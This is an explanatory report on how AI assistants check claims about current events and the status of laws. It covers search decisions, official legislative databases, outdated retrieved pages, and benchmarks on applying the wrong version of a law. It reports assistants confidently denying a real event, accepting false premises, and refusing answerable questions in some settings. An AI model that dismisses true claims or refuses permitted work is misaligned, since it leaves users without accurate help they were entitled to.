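US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife in an early-morning raid on 3 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Within hours, WIRED asked several AI assistants about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro. Perplexity, an AI search service, said that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

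WIRED called these answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). The centre asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, two days after the raid, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre concluded that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decides when to search. It argued that a company that advertises live search has sold a defective product if the product doesn't search when asked a plain question about current events.

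The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of one answer from 3 January and one from 5 January. More pages about the raid existed by the second date, and OpenAI could have changed its search settings in between. But the raid was already major news when WIRED asked, so a search would very probably have found it. The two explanations are also compatible, since the model did not know about the raid because of its cutoff and did not find out because it did not search. WIRED's explanation would be sufficient only for an assistant that cannot search.

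Perplexity's answer may have had a different cause. A spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. A filter like that works badly for claims about a law's status, because surprising claims about new laws particularly need checking. Perplexity's answer also stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which was true but was not evidence about January 2026.

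### How assistants decide to search

A developer can put rules about searching in the system prompt, but the model still has to apply them. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, measured how much models differ by sending the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. They then reran each model, with search switched off, on the prompts for which it had searched. A language model scored the answers for factuality on a scale up to 5.

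| Model | Prompts with a search | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, but its answers were only somewhat more complete and no more factual. These scores are rough, since the scoring model came within one point of human raters only 67 to 77 per cent of the time.

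Amani and colleagues also swapped the search instructions of several OpenAI models, using system prompts that other people had extracted and published. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched for 478 prompts instead of 634. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 169 prompts instead of 140. The instructions affected how often the models searched, but less than the choice of model did. A developer who adds "search when the user mentions a new law" to a prompt therefore needs to test whether the model then searches.

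*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions without search, with compulsory search, and with the choice left to the model. All four scored higher on the questions they chose not to search for, so they seem fairly good at recognising what they can answer from memory. They are worse at recognising when a search will help. On 500 questions about people, places and other named things, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it could choose, in which case it searched for 32 per cent of the questions. Picking the better answer to each question in hindsight would have given 0.94, with searches for 39 per cent. GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have, but often for the wrong questions.

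Searching can also make a good answer worse. Another model in the same test, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 150 questions well from memory and the other 350 poorly or only partly. Searching made 32 per cent of the good answers worse and improved 44 per cent of the rest. The search tool returned only titles, short extracts and links for up to five pages, so an assistant that opens the pages might do less damage.

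Models also keep searching for too long. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that models made 0.62 searches per question on average when 0.36 would have been enough. Accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then declined. For a status claim, the assistant can reasonably stop once it has read the official record and checked for anything newer.

### When a search is worth its cost

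A simple rule is to search when

chance of being wrong × cost of the error > cost of the search

The chance of being wrong is the chance that a reply given without a search will be wrong. The cost of the error is what the user, or anyone else the reply affects, would lose. The cost of the search includes the fee and the user's wait. The fees are small. Wu and colleagues report totals of $0.94 and $5.80 for GPT-5.5's searches, or at most about four cents per search. Suppose the whole cost of a search is ten cents.

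A user might mention legislation only in passing, as in "Congress finally passed that small-business AI bill, so my cousin is thrilled. What should I get her for her birthday?" The claim may well be false, but a gift suggestion doesn't depend on it. An error would do almost no harm, so the assistant has no reason to search.

A search becomes worthwhile if the user wants a toast congratulating the cousin on the new law. Suppose the bill had been introduced but not passed when the model's data ended, so the claim is about 38 per cent likely to be true, as calculated earlier. If a mistaken toast would cause a dollar's worth of embarrassment, the expected loss without a search is about 62 cents, well above the ten cents a search costs.

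A compliance deadline is a much easier case. Suppose a company that sells recruitment software asks for a work plan "now that the AI Act deadline has moved", and a wrong date would cost it $50,000. Even if the assistant is 99 per cent sure that the deadline has moved, the expected loss is $500. Searching is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below one in 500,000, and no model is that accurate about legislation.

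When the stakes are high, a model should search whether it puts its chance of error at 1 per cent or 30 per cent, so the rule is fairly safe to use even though models misjudge their own knowledge. A developer could therefore skip the calculation and have the assistant search whenever its reply depends on a law's current status and the user might act on it.

The rule is exact only if a search removes all chance of error, which it often doesn't. A more exact version uses the reduction in the chance of error instead of the chance itself. If the chance of error is 30 per cent before a search and 5 per cent after it, the value of searching is 25 per cent of the harm the error would cause. If the search is likely to return an old page, it may have no value or even do harm. Much of the value of searching therefore depends on which page the assistant reads.

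### Checking a claim step by step

Suppose a British employer writes in December 2026, "The six-month rule for unfair dismissal is in force now, so what do I owe someone with eight months' service?" An assistant could check the claim as follows.

1. Identify the measure and the jurisdiction. The user means the qualifying period in the Employment Rights Act 2025. When a claim concerns a single clause, the assistant has to follow that clause, because a bill can become law without it, as H.R. 1 did without the AI moratorium. If the conversation doesn't show which country or state the user means, it is quicker to ask than to check several.

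2. Write a query that doesn't assume the claim. Assistants shorten what users write: in real conversations, Amani and colleagues found that nearly 80 per cent of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. A phrase like "now in force" can easily survive the shortening. A search for "six-month dismissal rule now in force" favours pages with those words, such as the law firm's note from January 2026 that called the measure "in force" a year before it was due to apply. "Employment Rights Act 2025 unfair dismissal commencement date" suits either answer.

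3. Open the official record and read the page itself, since the extract in a list of search results often lacks the context. For example, extracts for a question about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that these were dates of different events in the company's history. Extracts about a bill can mix up its introduction, its votes and its start date in the same way.

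4. Read the latest action and its date. For the AI for Main Street Act, this is the referral to a Senate committee, so the bill is not law. The British act has received Royal Assent, so it is law, but the six-month rule may not apply yet.

5. Check the commencement provisions. A research guide from the University of Strathclyde explains that when an act leaves its start date to a minister, the date is in a separate commencement order, which the assistant then has to find and read. The six-month period covers dismissals that take effect from 1 January 2027, so the employer is early.

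6. Check for later amendments and court orders. An assistant that read only the original text of the EU's AI Act would miss the postponement of the high-risk duties. A court order usually leaves the text of a law unchanged, so the assistant has to look for it separately, in news reports and then in the court's own records.

The assistant can skip steps when the answer is already clear. If a bill is still in committee, for instance, the assistant doesn't need to check whether it has come into force.

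### What the official databases show

Congress.gov, legislation.gov.uk and EUR-Lex are free and hold most of the records needed for the examples so far. The delays in the table below come from a third-party copy of Congress.gov's *Coverage Dates for Congress.gov Collections*, from legislation.gov.uk's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* and, for EUR-Lex, from *Consolidation of the European Union legislation and codification*, an EU Council note from about 2016.

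| | Congress.gov | legislation.gov.uk | EUR-Lex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Bills in the US Congress and the laws they become | UK acts and regulations | EU laws and the Official Journal |
| Shows status through | The latest action, with its date, and a list of all actions | Marks on provisions not yet in force, and a list of changes still to be made to the text | An "in force" label and a dated list of versions |
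| Usual delay | Actions: about 8 a.m. the next morning. Text of Senate bills: at least five business days | New laws: within 24 hours of printing. Amended text: up to three months | Amended text: a few weeks in most cases |
| Leaves out | State laws and court orders | Bills still before Parliament, and some older regulations | Start dates of individual articles, in the "in force" label |

Congress.gov is the quickest of the three for tracking a bill's progress. Reiter (2024) explains in *Modernizing Congressional Data* that the House sends a file of the previous day's activity in the early hours. Later files, sent close to real time, show when a bill goes to the president. The text of a bill takes longer because the Government Publishing Office has to prepare it first. The morning after a vote, an assistant may therefore find an up-to-date list of actions alongside text that still includes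 a clause the Senate has just removed. At that point, the list of actions and the Congressional Record, which usually appears by 10 a.m., are safer sources than the bill text. GovInfo, the Publishing Office's site, provides a second official history of each bill, usually updated the day after the Record comes out.

Legislation.gov.uk publishes new acts quickly, but its text of older acts can be out of date after a new act amends them. Its editors have to add each amendment to the older acts, which they aim to do within three months of the amendment coming into force. Until then, a box at the top of the page lists the changes they have still to make. The box can also be out of date, because the editors need four to eight weeks to work out what a new law changes, and sometimes longer for a large act. During those weeks, a page can show no known outstanding changes even though Parliament has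 just changed the provision.

The page for the *Social Housing (Regulation) Act 2023, Part 1* (2023) reports no known outstanding effects, but it also warns that some of the provisions shown are "prospective", meaning not yet in force. An assistant would be wrong to take the first notice as a sign that everything below it is binding. Commencement can also take years. A minister made the twenty-first commencement order under the Welfare Reform Act 2012 in January 2015.

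The site's data files mark known amendments that the editors have not yet made to the text, according to its page on the *Limitations* of the data service. An assistant that reads these files, and not just the text, could warn a user that a provision has changed or is about to.

EUR-Lex displays an "in force" label for each act. The label covers the whole act, so it would have been correct for the AI Act at any time since 1 August 2024, even though the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. To check whether a particular duty applies yet, the assistant has to read the act's article on application.

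The site also offers consolidated texts, which combine an act with its later amendments. EUR-Lex states that these have no legal effect and serve only as documentation, so the Official Journal settles any dispute. They are still the easiest way to read amended law. EUR-Lex lists the version that applies today first, in bold, and a notice at the top of the text warns of changes that it may not include. One of the site's help pages describes the date in the text's heading as when the latest amendment becomes applicable, while EUR-Lex's *Exploring a consolidated text* describes it as when the amendment came into force. EU law treats these as different events, so the assistant should take start dates from the articles themselves.

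### When a record is incomplete

A line such as "no known outstanding changes" can mislead a model even when it has enough evidence to notice the error. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with internet standards, which replace one another much as laws do. They wrote answers that cited a standard that a newer one had replaced, and asked four models to find the error. Each model saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence mentioning the replacement. In some runs it also saw a line from a record of replacements. For 24 answers, the researchers had deleted the replacement from this record, so the line wrongly showed the old standard as in force.

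| Model | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

All four models did worse with the record than without it. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. After a warning that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma caught most of the cases the record had made it miss. The warning also brought back false alarms about documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced.

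The test covered whole documents, and most changes to legislation affect only parts of an act. Even so, its result is a reason for programs that pass pages from legislation.gov.uk to a model to add a short note that the list of changes may be two months behind. The note can prompt the model to look for recent amending laws.

### When retrieved pages disagree

A search usually returns several pages, which may disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sorted such disagreements into types because each type calls for a different answer. They collected 458 questions, with about nine search results each, and had trained annotators assign each question to one of five categories. The table uses their categories and recommended answers, with new legislative examples.

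| Category | Questions | Example with a bill | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Every page gives the same date of assent | Answer directly, without hedging |
| Complementary information | 115 | One page reports that the House passed the bill, another that the Senate has not voted | Combine the facts |
| Conflicting opinions | 115 | Two law firms disagree about whether a clause covers contractors | Present both views neutrally |
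| Outdated information | 62 | A page from June describes a clause that lawmakers removed in July | Use the current information, and mention the older version if useful |
| Misinformation | 5 | A page gives a false date for a vote | Ignore the false page |

Pages that contradict each other about a bill will most often contain complementary or outdated information. An assistant that mistakes either one for a difference of opinion may write that "sources disagree about whether the bill passed" when the record is clear. In a sample of its errors, the best model often made this kind of mistake, hedging or listing several possible answers when the sources didn't conflict or some were outdated.

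The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right category only 65 per cent of the time. Without any guidance on conflicts, the models gave the recommended kind of answer 59 to 68 per cent of the time. Telling them the correct category raised this by 24 percentage points on average. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better. But the size of the improvement suggests that the tested models could already write the right kind of answer and mostly failed to identify which kind the question needed.

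Somewhat newer models still have trouble with contradictory sources. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-Mini contradictory search results. About 51 per cent of the claims in its answers were supported by one page and contradicted by another. Asking for a balanced answer reduced this by only about one percentage point. The questions were matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would get a bill's status wrong.

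It is safer to rank sources by how close they are to the official record, and to use their dates only to choose between sources of the same kind. For outdated information, Cattan and colleagues recommend preferring the most recent source. That works for the number of people who have visited the space station, but it can fail for a law, because a newer page may describe a change that hasn't happened yet. The Ukrainian article that treated the AI Act's postponement as done in June 2026 was newer than the vendor's page that correctly gave 2 August as the binding date. The right version of the law may also be an old one if the question concerns past events.

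### How an old page can spoil a right answer

The harm from an outdated page is clearest when the model would have answered correctly without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, including 100 from law. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. The researchers first asked each model the questions without any document and kept only the cases it got right. They then added one short passage, based on a real official source, that gave the old answer.

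In the main test, the prompt instructed the model to follow the document over its own knowledge when the two conflicted. With this instruction, the old legal passage spoiled about 62 per cent of the right answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 61 per cent from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. For Llama 3.1, it spoiled 20 per cent from the small model and 35 per cent from the large one, so using a larger model did not prevent the problem. Even with GPT-5.5, a stronger and more recent model, an outdated document spoiled 74 of 83 right answers to medical questions.

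These numbers partly reflect the models following instructions, since the prompt told them to trust the document. Without that instruction, and with a plain heading that gave the document's year, the old passage still caused the small Llama to lose 30 per cent of its right answers on medicine and the small Qwen to lose 37 per cent. With the instruction, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent. Many developers give their assistants a similar instruction to stop them from making things up. It works well as long as the documents are current. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied up-to-date passages instead, six open models gave the right answer in at least 86 of 87 cases.

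The same study also tested whether a model can tell from dates that a document no longer applies. For each of 50 changes in guidance or rules, the old document and the question stayed the same, and only the date on which the model was supposedly answering changed. The old answer was right for the earlier date and the new answer for the later date. With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50, and Llama switched in 47 or 50, depending on whether the statement was in a sentence or a table. The small models improved much less.

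For legislation, a program can often add a statement of when a version applied automatically. According to EUR-Lex's *Methodology on Consolidation*, each version of a consolidated text is identified by its start date, so one version ends when the next begins. A program that fetches the original text of the AI Act could add "this version applied until 26 July 2026" before passing it to the model. This would probably help a large model more than the publication date does.

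Sorting search results by date also helps, but less. Ahmed and colleagues built sets of one current and two outdated documents and ranked them by relevance and date. When the dates were accurate, this reduced the share of spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top. Wrong dates are probably common, because websites often show the date of their last redesign or a minor edit.

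Asking the model whether a document is out of date isn't a reliable filter either. In a separate test, one of the Llama models labelled every outdated medical document as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Models also sometimes identified a document as outdated and still relied on it.

### When only news reports exist

Sometimes news sites report a vote or signature that the official record doesn't show. What this means depends on how long ago the event supposedly happened and whether publication is part of making the law.

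In the United States, a bill can become law before Congress.gov shows it. Suppose a user writes on a Tuesday evening that the president signed a bill that afternoon. Congress.gov shows that both chambers passed the bill and that it went to the White House the week before, and several news outlets report the signing. The missing signature is hardly evidence against the claim, because the site may not have been updated yet. Nearly all bills that reach the president become law, so the assistant can treat the claim as very likely true, attribute it to the news reports, and give the last official action with its date. If the user instead says the president signed the bill a week ago and Congress.gov still doesn't show the signature, that is strong evidence that something is wrong. Perhaps the user means a different bill.

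The European Union is different because its legislation has to appear in the Official Journal before it can take effect. The AI Act's postponement was published there 25 days after the final vote, and an assistant that checked the Journal in between would have correctly concluded that the deadline had not changed. It should have kept giving 2 August as the binding date, however many articles reported the vote, while explaining that the postponement would very likely take effect before then.

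In Britain, a new commencement order is the change most likely to be missing from an act's page on legislation.gov.uk. The order can appear on the site within a day of printing, but the act's page may take weeks to reflect it. If a news report mentions an order, the assistant should therefore search the site for the order itself and not rely on the act's page.

News reports are better evidence of an event than of a law's exact wording. A reporter who watched a vote will usually get the result right, but the article may describe a clause from an earlier draft. If the official text isn't out yet, Congress.gov's coverage page suggests looking for it on committee websites or in the House's list of bills due for consideration. Until the assistant finds the text, it can tell the user that the bill passed but shouldn't describe the details of a late amendment as settled.

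The assistant should also check whether reports come from independent sources, such as a local reporter's account and a senator's statement. Ten articles that repeat one agency story are a single piece of evidence. If there is only one report, or reports contradict each other on whether the vote was final, the assistant should fall back on its estimate from the bill's last confirmed stage. It can raise that estimate if a good newspaper reports the vote, but it should treat the claim as unsettled until an official source confirms it.

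## What tests on law and public rules have found

A model that finds the right law can still apply it to the wrong events, and a model that cannot search must rely on what it learned in training. Several research teams have measured both problems by asking models about laws that changed. The models sometimes applied a version of the law that a newer one had replaced (*staleness*), and sometimes made the opposite error of applying the latest version to events that an earlier version governs (*newer-law bias*).

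### Early tests with false premises

In the best-known early tests, published as *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, a team based mostly at Stanford University, asked language models specific questions about US federal court cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58 per cent of the time and Llama 2 did so 88 per cent of the time. Some questions contained a false premise, which the models often accepted. For example, the team asked what year a decision was overruled when no court had ever overruled it. This is close to a status claim, since the user assumes that a piece of law is no longer valid.

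Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial legal research tools that look up documents before they answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) reports that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of about 200 questions. The researchers asked one tool why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had joined the majority, but the tool accepted the premise and added more false information. Looking up documents reduced the number of false answers but didn't make the tools reliable at correcting a user. The products and models tested are now old.

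### German laws that changed after the cutoff

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested staleness directly, using six German codes on subjects such as civil law, tax, building and criminal procedure. A language model compared successive versions of a provision and wrote a question whose answer depended on the difference. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked the 697 resulting questions and kept 312, rejecting those where, for example, the change was only editorial or both versions led to the same result.

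Of the 312 questions, 115 concern amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024. The two models tested on them, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were trained on data that ended before that date.

In one of these questions, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant cannot find another home and emails an objection on 20 February, explaining the hardship that moving would cause. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it isn't a letter signed by hand. The landlord would have been right until the end of 2024, because section 574b of the German Civil Code required written form, which means a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, the section has required only "text form", a legible statement on a durable medium that names the sender. An email meets that requirement, so the objection is valid.

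A model whose knowledge covers only the older version will give an answer that favors the landlord. If the tenant had told it that "an email is enough now", it might well have rejected the claim, and the tenant might have given up a home unnecessarily.

Prior and colleagues had the models answer the questions from memory, with their own web search tools, and with each of two forms of *date-filtered retrieval*, which fetches provisions from a database and leaves out every version that did not apply on the relevant date. Another language model scored each answer on several criteria. A legal expert independently scored 192 answers, and the two sets of scores agreed closely. The table gives the share of answers with full marks.

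| Setting | Model | Right outcome | Right reasoning | Right version | Refusals (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| Memory | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Web search | ChatGPT-5.1 | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| Web search | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| Date-filtered, by similarity | ChatGPT-5.1 | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| Date-filtered, by similarity | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |
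| Date-filtered, by table of contents | ChatGPT-5.1 | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| Date-filtered, by table of contents | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |

The 40 per cent score for ChatGPT-5.1 from memory overstates what the model knew. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing at random would get about half of those right. A model can also reach the right outcome through two mistakes that cancel out. In the tenancy case, a model that applied the old rule and forgot that "written form" requires a signature would correctly say that the email was valid. ChatGPT-5.1 got 46 of the 115 outcomes right but gave no fully correct explanations, and it applied the right version of the law in only 16 answers.

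The prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. The memory setting provided no texts, so a model that followed the prompt literally would have refused every question. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, and Claude refused 22 times. Those refusals lowered Claude's outcome score but also meant that it gave slightly fewer wrong answers (about 65, against 69 for ChatGPT). Apart from these refusals, the models seldom expressed doubt and confidently applied rules that were no longer in force.

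Web search helped Claude far more than ChatGPT, which applied the right version barely more often with search than from memory. Each model decided whether to search, so ChatGPT may have searched less. In the comparison by Amani and colleagues described earlier, a later OpenAI model searched for far fewer prompts than a later Claude model. The two models tested here with and without search are well behind current ones, so the gap between those settings is more informative than the individual scores.

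### How date-filtered retrieval works

The system that Prior and colleagues built follows five steps.

1. A simple pattern-matching program finds the relevant date in the question.
2. The model names the code that applies, such as the Civil Code.
3. The program removes every version of a provision that was not in force on that date.
4. The system picks the relevant provisions from what is left. In one variant, it converts the question and the provisions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and takes the six closest passages. In the other, the model reads the code's table of contents and chooses.
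5. The model receives the full text of those provisions and answers.

The two ways of picking provisions did about equally well. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the date filter for some of the questions. The filter therefore seems to matter more than how provisions are picked, although part of the advantage over web search must come from using a clean database of statutes.

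A developer copying this system needs a database of every past version, and Germany has no official one that a program can read. Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private site. EUR-Lex's dated versions would make the filter fairly easy to build for EU law, but the editing delays at legislation.gov.uk would weaken it for British law.

The test questions also made the first step easy, because each was written around a dated event. Real users write "my landlord says my email doesn't count" and give no date. If an assistant silently assumes today's date, it will give the wrong answer to a tenant who objected in December 2024. It should ask when the tenant sent the email, or give the answers for emails sent before and after 1 January 2025.

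Even when given the right provisions, the models gave fully correct reasoning in only about half of their answers. This may not matter to someone who just needs to know whether an email was enough, but a lawyer who has to cite the reason in a letter would still have to check it.

### When "the law changed" is true but doesn't help

A user can be right that a law has changed but wrong about the effect of the change. Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events happened, with some exceptions. An assistant can therefore correctly confirm that a law is new and still give wrong advice by applying it to earlier events.

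Prior and colleagues wrote 113 questions of this kind about single provisions. In one, a German police officer stops a driver on 3 March 2017, suspects drunk driving and orders a blood sample without asking the judge on duty. At that time, the police needed a judge's order unless the delay would endanger the investigation, so the officer acted unlawfully. An amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 lets the police order the sample themselves in certain traffic cases. If the driver's friend says "the police don't need a judge for that any more", the friend is right, but the old rule still governs this case.

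Another 84 questions require several provisions, some of them in an older version. In one example, an auditor negligently approves a company's false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies current law would award the company the full loss, €200,000 too much.

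The researchers used newer models for these questions. The table shows how often each reached the right outcome on the 113 single-provision questions.

| Model | Memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

ChatGPT-5.2 did no better with web search than from memory. It did much better with date-filtered retrieval, and some of its remaining failures were refusals. It declined to answer 11 to 15 of the questions when given the statutes, compared with one when working from memory. DeepSeek gained little from any of the methods.

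Some of the errors with web search probably occur because search engines tend to return the current text of a law. When Prior and colleagues split the questions at October 2014, answers with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on later events than on earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other settings showed no statistically significant difference, so the researchers call their evidence for a bias towards recent law mixed.

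### A strong preference for the newer law in China

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, found a much clearer bias. In 2021 a new Civil Code replaced several older Chinese statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law, but courts still apply the older statutes to many earlier events. For example, a judge in 2023 might have to decide a dispute about a guarantee from 2016.

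The TALD-Bench test draws on 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts cited the older statutes in half of them and the Civil Code in the other half. The model reads the facts and the claimant's demands, but not the court's reasoning, and must name the right version of each provision that applies. Its score is the number of provisions that both it and the court cite in the same version, divided by the number that either cites. If the court cites two articles of the old Contract Law and the model cites the two matching articles of the Civil Code, the model scores 0.

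Huang and colleagues ran nine models on samples of 100 cases of each kind, with four repetitions. All nine scored above 0.70 on cases governed by the new Civil Code and below 0.25 on cases governed by the older law. For each model, between 69 and 94 per cent of errors were citing the Civil Code where the older law applied, and at most 14 per cent were the reverse.

The models could recognise the older statutes. When shown a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, they answered correctly 88 to 100 per cent of the time. They also scored above 80 per cent on a short quiz about the rules for choosing between old and new law. But they mostly failed to apply this knowledge to actual cases.

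More reasoning time did not reliably help. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.24 at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.03 at every setting. A short hint to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied retroactively helped much more, even though it gave no rule for choosing a version of the law.

| Model | Score on old-law cases | With the short hint |
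|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.13–0.15 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking mode | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.10–0.13 |

A developer could easily add a hint like this to a system prompt. However, the team compared the hints only on cases governed by older law. A model that switched to older law whenever someone mentioned timing would also have improved on those cases, but it would do worse on cases governed by newer law. The hint therefore needs testing on both kinds of case before anyone relies on it. Even with the hint, every model in the table scored 0.50 or lower.

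Huang and colleagues measured how certain four of the models were when writing about versions and dates. With the hints, the models spread their predictions over more possible next words at those points. This fits the idea that a model normally settles on the familiar new code too early and that the hint makes it reconsider, but the measurement cannot prove it.

### Similar results from Korea, and a test of memory for dates

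A smaller Korean test, *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), shows the same imbalance. The model reads a summary of a judgment and a description of a legal change, then chooses which of four combinations of dates for the act and the trial would allow a court to reach the same result. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was right 60 per cent of the time when the new rule governed and 5 per cent when the old one did. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong period in the old-rule cases. At high effort, it scored 77 per cent under the new rule and 49 per cent under the old. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 82 and 72 per cent respectively at low effort.

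Reasoning helped more here than in the Chinese test, perhaps because the Korean questions describe the legal change and ask about dates outright, so they already contain something like the Chinese hint. The Korean test has only 100 questions on timing, and just 8 concern amendments to statutes. The rest are about constitutional rulings and changes in precedent, so the results are weaker evidence about legislation than the Chinese ones.

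Jung and colleagues also tested whether models notice when they need another provision to answer. When GPT-5 had only some of the relevant provisions, its accuracy fell from 72 to 65 per cent as reasoning effort rose from minimal to low. The researchers suggest that the model supplied the missing content from memory. An assistant that has found an amending act but not its transition clause could make the same mistake, and longer reasoning might make it more confident in an incomplete answer.

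*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the more basic question of whether models remember when Chinese statutes were in force. Some of its questions are close to status claims, such as whether China's Arbitration Law was in force on 25 July 1995 (it was not). The table shows results for two models on three kinds of question, each with 450 to 485 examples.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, thinking | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, thinking |
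|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did this version take effect? | 79% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| Which version was in force on this date? | 60% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Was this version in force on this date? | 67% | 91% | 64% | 93% |

With thinking turned off, Gemini gave the exact start date for 88 per cent of the versions but judged correctly whether a version was in force only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The model evidently could produce many of the dates it needed but failed to compare them. An assistant that has to judge a status claim from memory should therefore write down the dates it can recall before comparing them with the date in the claim.

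Thinking hardly changed how often these two models named the version in force, although it helped some weaker models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, rose from 46 to 58 per cent. In about 85 per cent of the errors on this question across all the models tested, the model named the right statute but gave the wrong version label or none. When GPT-5.4 answered without thinking, most of its errors of this kind were missing labels. The test treats a title without a label as the original version, so these answers referred to the law before any amendment. With thinking, GPT-5.4 left out fewer labels but invented more.

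### Finding the date that counts

These results support filtering by date, but the filter works only if someone has chosen the right date. Huang and colleagues point out that a dispute may involve several events and that the law decides which of them counts. Chinese courts may also apply a newer provision to earlier events if, for example, the older law left a gap or the newer one better protects the parties' rights. A search system that filters by date cannot determine by itself which version of the law applies, even if it was trained with reinforcement learning for legal research.

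Filtering laws by date can retrieve the wrong version, as the British unfair dismissal rule shows. A worker might say, "I started in January 2026, and the law now says six months." The only date in the message is the start of the job, but the qualifying period depends on when the job ends. A program that filters by January 2026 will retrieve the two-year rule, even for someone who loses the job in February 2027 and needs only six months' service. Filtering by today's date can also fail, because the worker may be asking about a dismissal planned for next month.

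An assistant should therefore read the transition clause before deciding which date to use. The clause names the event that matters, such as the end of a job or the day a company first put an AI system on the market. The assistant can then look for that date in the conversation, or ask for it, and apply the version that was in force. Nobody has tested this order of steps against the simpler filter, but the examples are good reason to expect it to produce fewer errors.

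### Tests of assistants in public use

The studies so far used questions written for lawyers. Tests of public assistants cover the kinds of questions ordinary people ask, but usually mix law with other subjects.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the main results of the broadcasters' study whose toolkit supplied earlier examples. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, generated in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common cause, and 20 per cent of all answers had a significant accuracy problem. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

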